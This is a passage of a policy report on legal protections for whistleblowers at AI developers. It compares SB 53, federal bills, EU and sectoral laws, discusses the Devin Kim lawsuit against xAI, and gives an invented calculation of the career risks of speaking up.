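Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel and update them monthly on any investigation. At least once a quarter, these developers must share the reports and their responses with officers and directors, except anyone the report accuses. OpenAI's policy lets managers choose which concerns reach the board, but SB 53 removes that choice for these reports.

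A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover attorney's fees. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other covered employees. The order stays in force during an appeal.

### The bills in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced in May 2025, would protect more people and more kinds of warning. It would protect current and former employees and contractors at any company who report a violation of federal law, or an employer's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. The bill would also protect reports of security weaknesses that might let someone steal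 advanced AI, the subject of Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board.

A whistleblower who won a case would get their job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration.

The bill went to a Senate committee the day Grassley introduced it. Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* listed no further action as of June 2026. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. In August, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) was still urging Congress to adopt the protections. Koch runs AIWI, so he is a campaigner as well as an expert.

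Other federal bills could leave AI staff with less protection than they have now. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a House draft from June that protects only reports of violations of federal law. A successor from July, the FRONTIER Act, has no whistleblower section and would displace SB 53, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a Senate draft would also override state AI laws. On October 9, three House members introduced a separate bill to protect whistleblowers at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction, according to *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky, 2026). One of that bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, also promoted the FRONTIER Act.

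### Protection in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act relies on an existing directive that protects whistleblowers in many fields. Since August 2, 2026, that protection has extended to people who report breaches of the AI Act, provided they have reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true. The directive covers contractors, volunteers and trainees as well as employees. If someone shows that they made a report and then suffered harm at work, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason.

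The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a careless safety assessment is more likely to be illegal in Europe than in most of the United States. The EU Whistleblower Directive also protects people who go to the press if authorities failed to act on an earlier report or the danger to the public is imminent or obvious. But the directive works through each member country's employment law, and would probably do little for a researcher working for an American company in San Francisco.

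### Aviation and securities law

Grassley's bill borrows its complaint procedure from the federal law that protects aviation workers. That law gives a worker 90 days to complain to the Department of Labor about retaliation. Wilson and colleagues report that the department's investigation of John Barnett's complaint against Boeing took nearly four years, and that three more passed before he gave his deposition. Grassley's bill would let a whistleblower take the case to a federal jury if the department had not decided it within 180 days.

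The aviation law also depends on violations of safety rules. This matters less in an industry with thousands of detailed rules, because a dangerous practice usually breaks one of them. But Boeing said no rule required it to give the FAA the ten-second test result, so even aviation has dangers that no rule covers.

Under securities law, a whistleblower whose information leads the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to impose penalties of more than $1 million receives 10 to 30 percent of the money the agency collects. Bullock and Arnold put total awards at more than $2.2 billion for more than 444 people by mid-2025. That is about $5 million each, though a few very large awards raise the average.

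The SEC also enforces a rule against agreements that discourage people from contacting it. According to Sayidali and colleagues, imposing such an agreement is a violation even if it never silences anyone, and one case in fiscal year 2024 ended in an $18 million penalty. They want a similar rule for AI because the current bills would help people only after they had spoken. An employee who doesn't know that a contract is unenforceable will probably obey it.

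In July 2024, OpenAI employees used this rule in a complaint to the SEC about the company's restrictive agreements. They alleged that OpenAI had required staff to waive their right to whistleblower rewards and to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also argued that failing to keep public safety promises could mislead investors. Wilson and colleagues point out that under this argument, employees of a company that had promised nothing would have no protection. AIWI found no public record of any SEC action on the complaint, though five senators wrote to Sam Altman about it.

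| | Who is protected | What they can report | Remedy or reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53 | Court orders and attorney's fees, in addition to other state remedies |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Employees and contractors, current or former | A specific danger, a security weakness or a violation of federal law | Reinstatement and double back pay |
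| EU directive | Employees, contractors, volunteers and others | A breach of the AI Act | Varies by country |
| US aviation law | Aviation workers | Violations of air safety rules | Reinstatement, back pay and damages |
| US securities law | Employees who report to the SEC | Violations of securities law | Reinstatement, double back pay and possibly a reward |

### What Devin Kim has to prove

Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024 and soon rose to a leadership position, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, on June 9, 2026. *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, describes his allegations. Kim says that Elon Musk expected xAI to test its products properly, but that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder and Kim's supervisor, ignored this expectation and rejected the safety measures Kim wanted for the chatbot Grok. He says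 Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to speak to the company's leaders about AI safety.

xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment. Kim had only just filed the suit, so no court had tested his account. He seeks unspecified damages for retaliation and wrongful discharge under California law.

Kim lost his job before SB 53 took effect, so he has to connect his warnings to illegal conduct under the older law. In his complaint, he argues that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", including spreading weapons of mass destruction. A court may have to decide whether a prediction of future violations is enough. His case would be weaker if he had only warned that Grok was dangerous, even if the danger were the same.

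He also has to show that his complaints probably contributed to his dismissal, though they need not have been the only reason. If he succeeds, California law requires xAI to show by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have fired him anyway for legitimate reasons. SB 53 uses the same test. The timing Kim alleges would help his case, but xAI could point to any earlier records of poor performance.

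The test matters because companies usually give another reason for the dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. If employees had to disprove the company's explanation completely, few would win. Under California's test, the company must prove its explanation, but only after the employee has found enough evidence to connect the dismissal with the complaint.

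### How often speaking up harms a career

The best-known figures on retaliation come from corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the employees who exposed fraud under their own names, 82 percent said they were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. The figure rests on the employees' own allegations, and the sample leaves out anyone whose manager fixed a problem quietly, so it does not show that four in five people who raise a concern will suffer for it.

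Dyck and colleagues also found that rewards seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. Employees exposed 41 percent of frauds in health care, where people who reveal fraud against the government can receive part of what it recovers, but only 14 percent in other industries. Health care differs from those industries in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap is large, and people who come forward need an income afterwards.

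Rewards for whistleblowers would be harder to arrange in AI safety. The SEC pays whistleblowers a share of the penalties it collects, but a company that has broken no law pays no penalty. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* acknowledges that Grassley's bill offers no direct monetary awards. SB 53 offers none either, and its penalties are at most $1 million per violation. Even a 30 percent share of that would be $300,000, which may be much less than a researcher's unvested equity.

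Some people who speak up about AI have found good jobs afterwards. A few days before Kim sued, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, announced that he would be its president. A well-known safety researcher can move to a nonprofit or a rival company that values safety concerns, but a little-known contractor or junior engineer may not have the same options.

### An illustrative calculation

All the figures in this example are invented. An engineer has $2 million in unvested equity, which they will lose if the company fires them. They think that formally opposing a release carries a 20 percent chance of dismissal and a 5 percent chance of changing the decision. The expected loss is

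0.20 × $2 million = $400,000.

On financial grounds alone, the engineer should speak only if changing the decision is worth more to them than

$400,000 ÷ 0.05 = $8 million.

This break-even value is high because the engineer would probably have to take the risk many times to succeed once. The table shows how four changes would affect the value.

| | Chance of dismissal | Average loss if dismissed | Chance of changing the decision | Expected loss | Break-even value |
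|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 20% | $2 million | 5% | $400,000 | $8 million |
| Faster vesting: half the equity has already vested | 20% | $1 million | 5% | $200,000 | $4 million |
| Protected equity: only 1 in 10 dismissed employees loses it | 20% | $200,000 | 5% | $40,000 | $800,000 |
| Legal remedy: a 30% chance of recovering everything in court | 20% | $1.4 million | 5% | $280,000 | $5.6 million |
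| Joint statement with nine colleagues | 5% | $2 million | 15% | $100,000 | About $670,000 |

Faster vesting helps only if the company cannot take vested equity back. Daniel Kokotajlo's equity had already vested when OpenAI's exit terms put it at risk. Employees of private companies can often sell their shares only in sales that the company organizes, so an employee with $2 million in stock may still depend on the employer to turn it into cash.

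Protecting equity on dismissal helps employees more in this example. A company could let dismissed employees keep their unvested shares unless an arbitrator, whom the company did not choose alone, found serious misconduct. This would be expensive and would sometimes reward people fired for bad work. It also would not protect an employee who resigned after a year of bad reviews and dull assignments.

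The legal remedy does less, because the engineer might lose the case or wait years for the money. The calculation also leaves out legal fees and any salary the engineer loses in the meantime, and a court might find the value of private shares too speculative to award. But the threat of a lawsuit can also make a company less willing to fire someone, which would lower the expected loss further. Sayidali and colleagues propose adding a sentence to the federal bills that explicitly defines taking back equity as retaliation.

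Only the joint statement raises the chance of changing the decision. Managers can dismiss one engineer as a poor performer, but that explanation is harder to believe about ten. But the 15 percent belongs to the whole group, and the tenth signature may add very little to the first nine, so each engineer may prefer to let the others sign. They could avoid this by agreeing that no names will appear until ten people have signed.

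Pay terms can do little to make speaking up more likely to change a decision. If the engineer's chance of changing the decision were 0.5 percent instead of 5 percent, the break-even value would be $8 million again, even with protected equity. Many people would still speak because they care about the strangers who might be hurt, a motive not included in the calculation.

### Secrets, false alarms and weak claims

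Companies worry that whistleblower laws would let a disgruntled employee give valuable secrets to a competitor. SB 53 and Grassley's bill limit this risk by protecting only reports made to the government or inside the company. Wilson and colleagues add that the results of a safety test may not be a trade secret even if the method is. An employee could often say that a safeguard failed without revealing how the model works. Federal law already protects people who give trade secrets to the government in confidence to report a suspected violation of law, but it may not cover reports of a danger that breaks no law.

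SB 53 keeps employees' reports confidential by exempting them from public records requests, so outsiders may never learn about a warning that officials ignored. Starting in January 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of the reports, but without details that would identify anyone or reveal trade secrets. The employee therefore depends on an official who understands the problem and has the power to do something about it.

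A law that protects reasonable belief will also protect people who turn out to be wrong. This is necessary because a serious risk usually does not cause a disaster on any given occasion. If Challenger had landed safely, the engineers who opposed the launch would have looked wrong, even though their advice was right. Protecting only people who are proved right would discourage most of the warnings a company needs.

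Some employees may raise a concern because they expect to be fired for poor work and want a legal defense. SB 53 lets companies discipline people for unrelated conduct even while a court order is in force. But the high standard of proof could persuade a cautious company to keep someone it should dismiss, and the company would have to pay lawyers to defend a justified dismissal.

Rewards could attract weak claims, though Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that stronger financial incentives led to more frivolous suits in health care. The SEC also pays only when the information leads to a successful case, which discourages guesses. An AI reward would need a different test where no law had been broken, such as an agency's finding that the reported danger was real and that the company had not dealt with it. The agency would need experts who could judge a frontier model, and it would be competing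 with AI companies to hire them.
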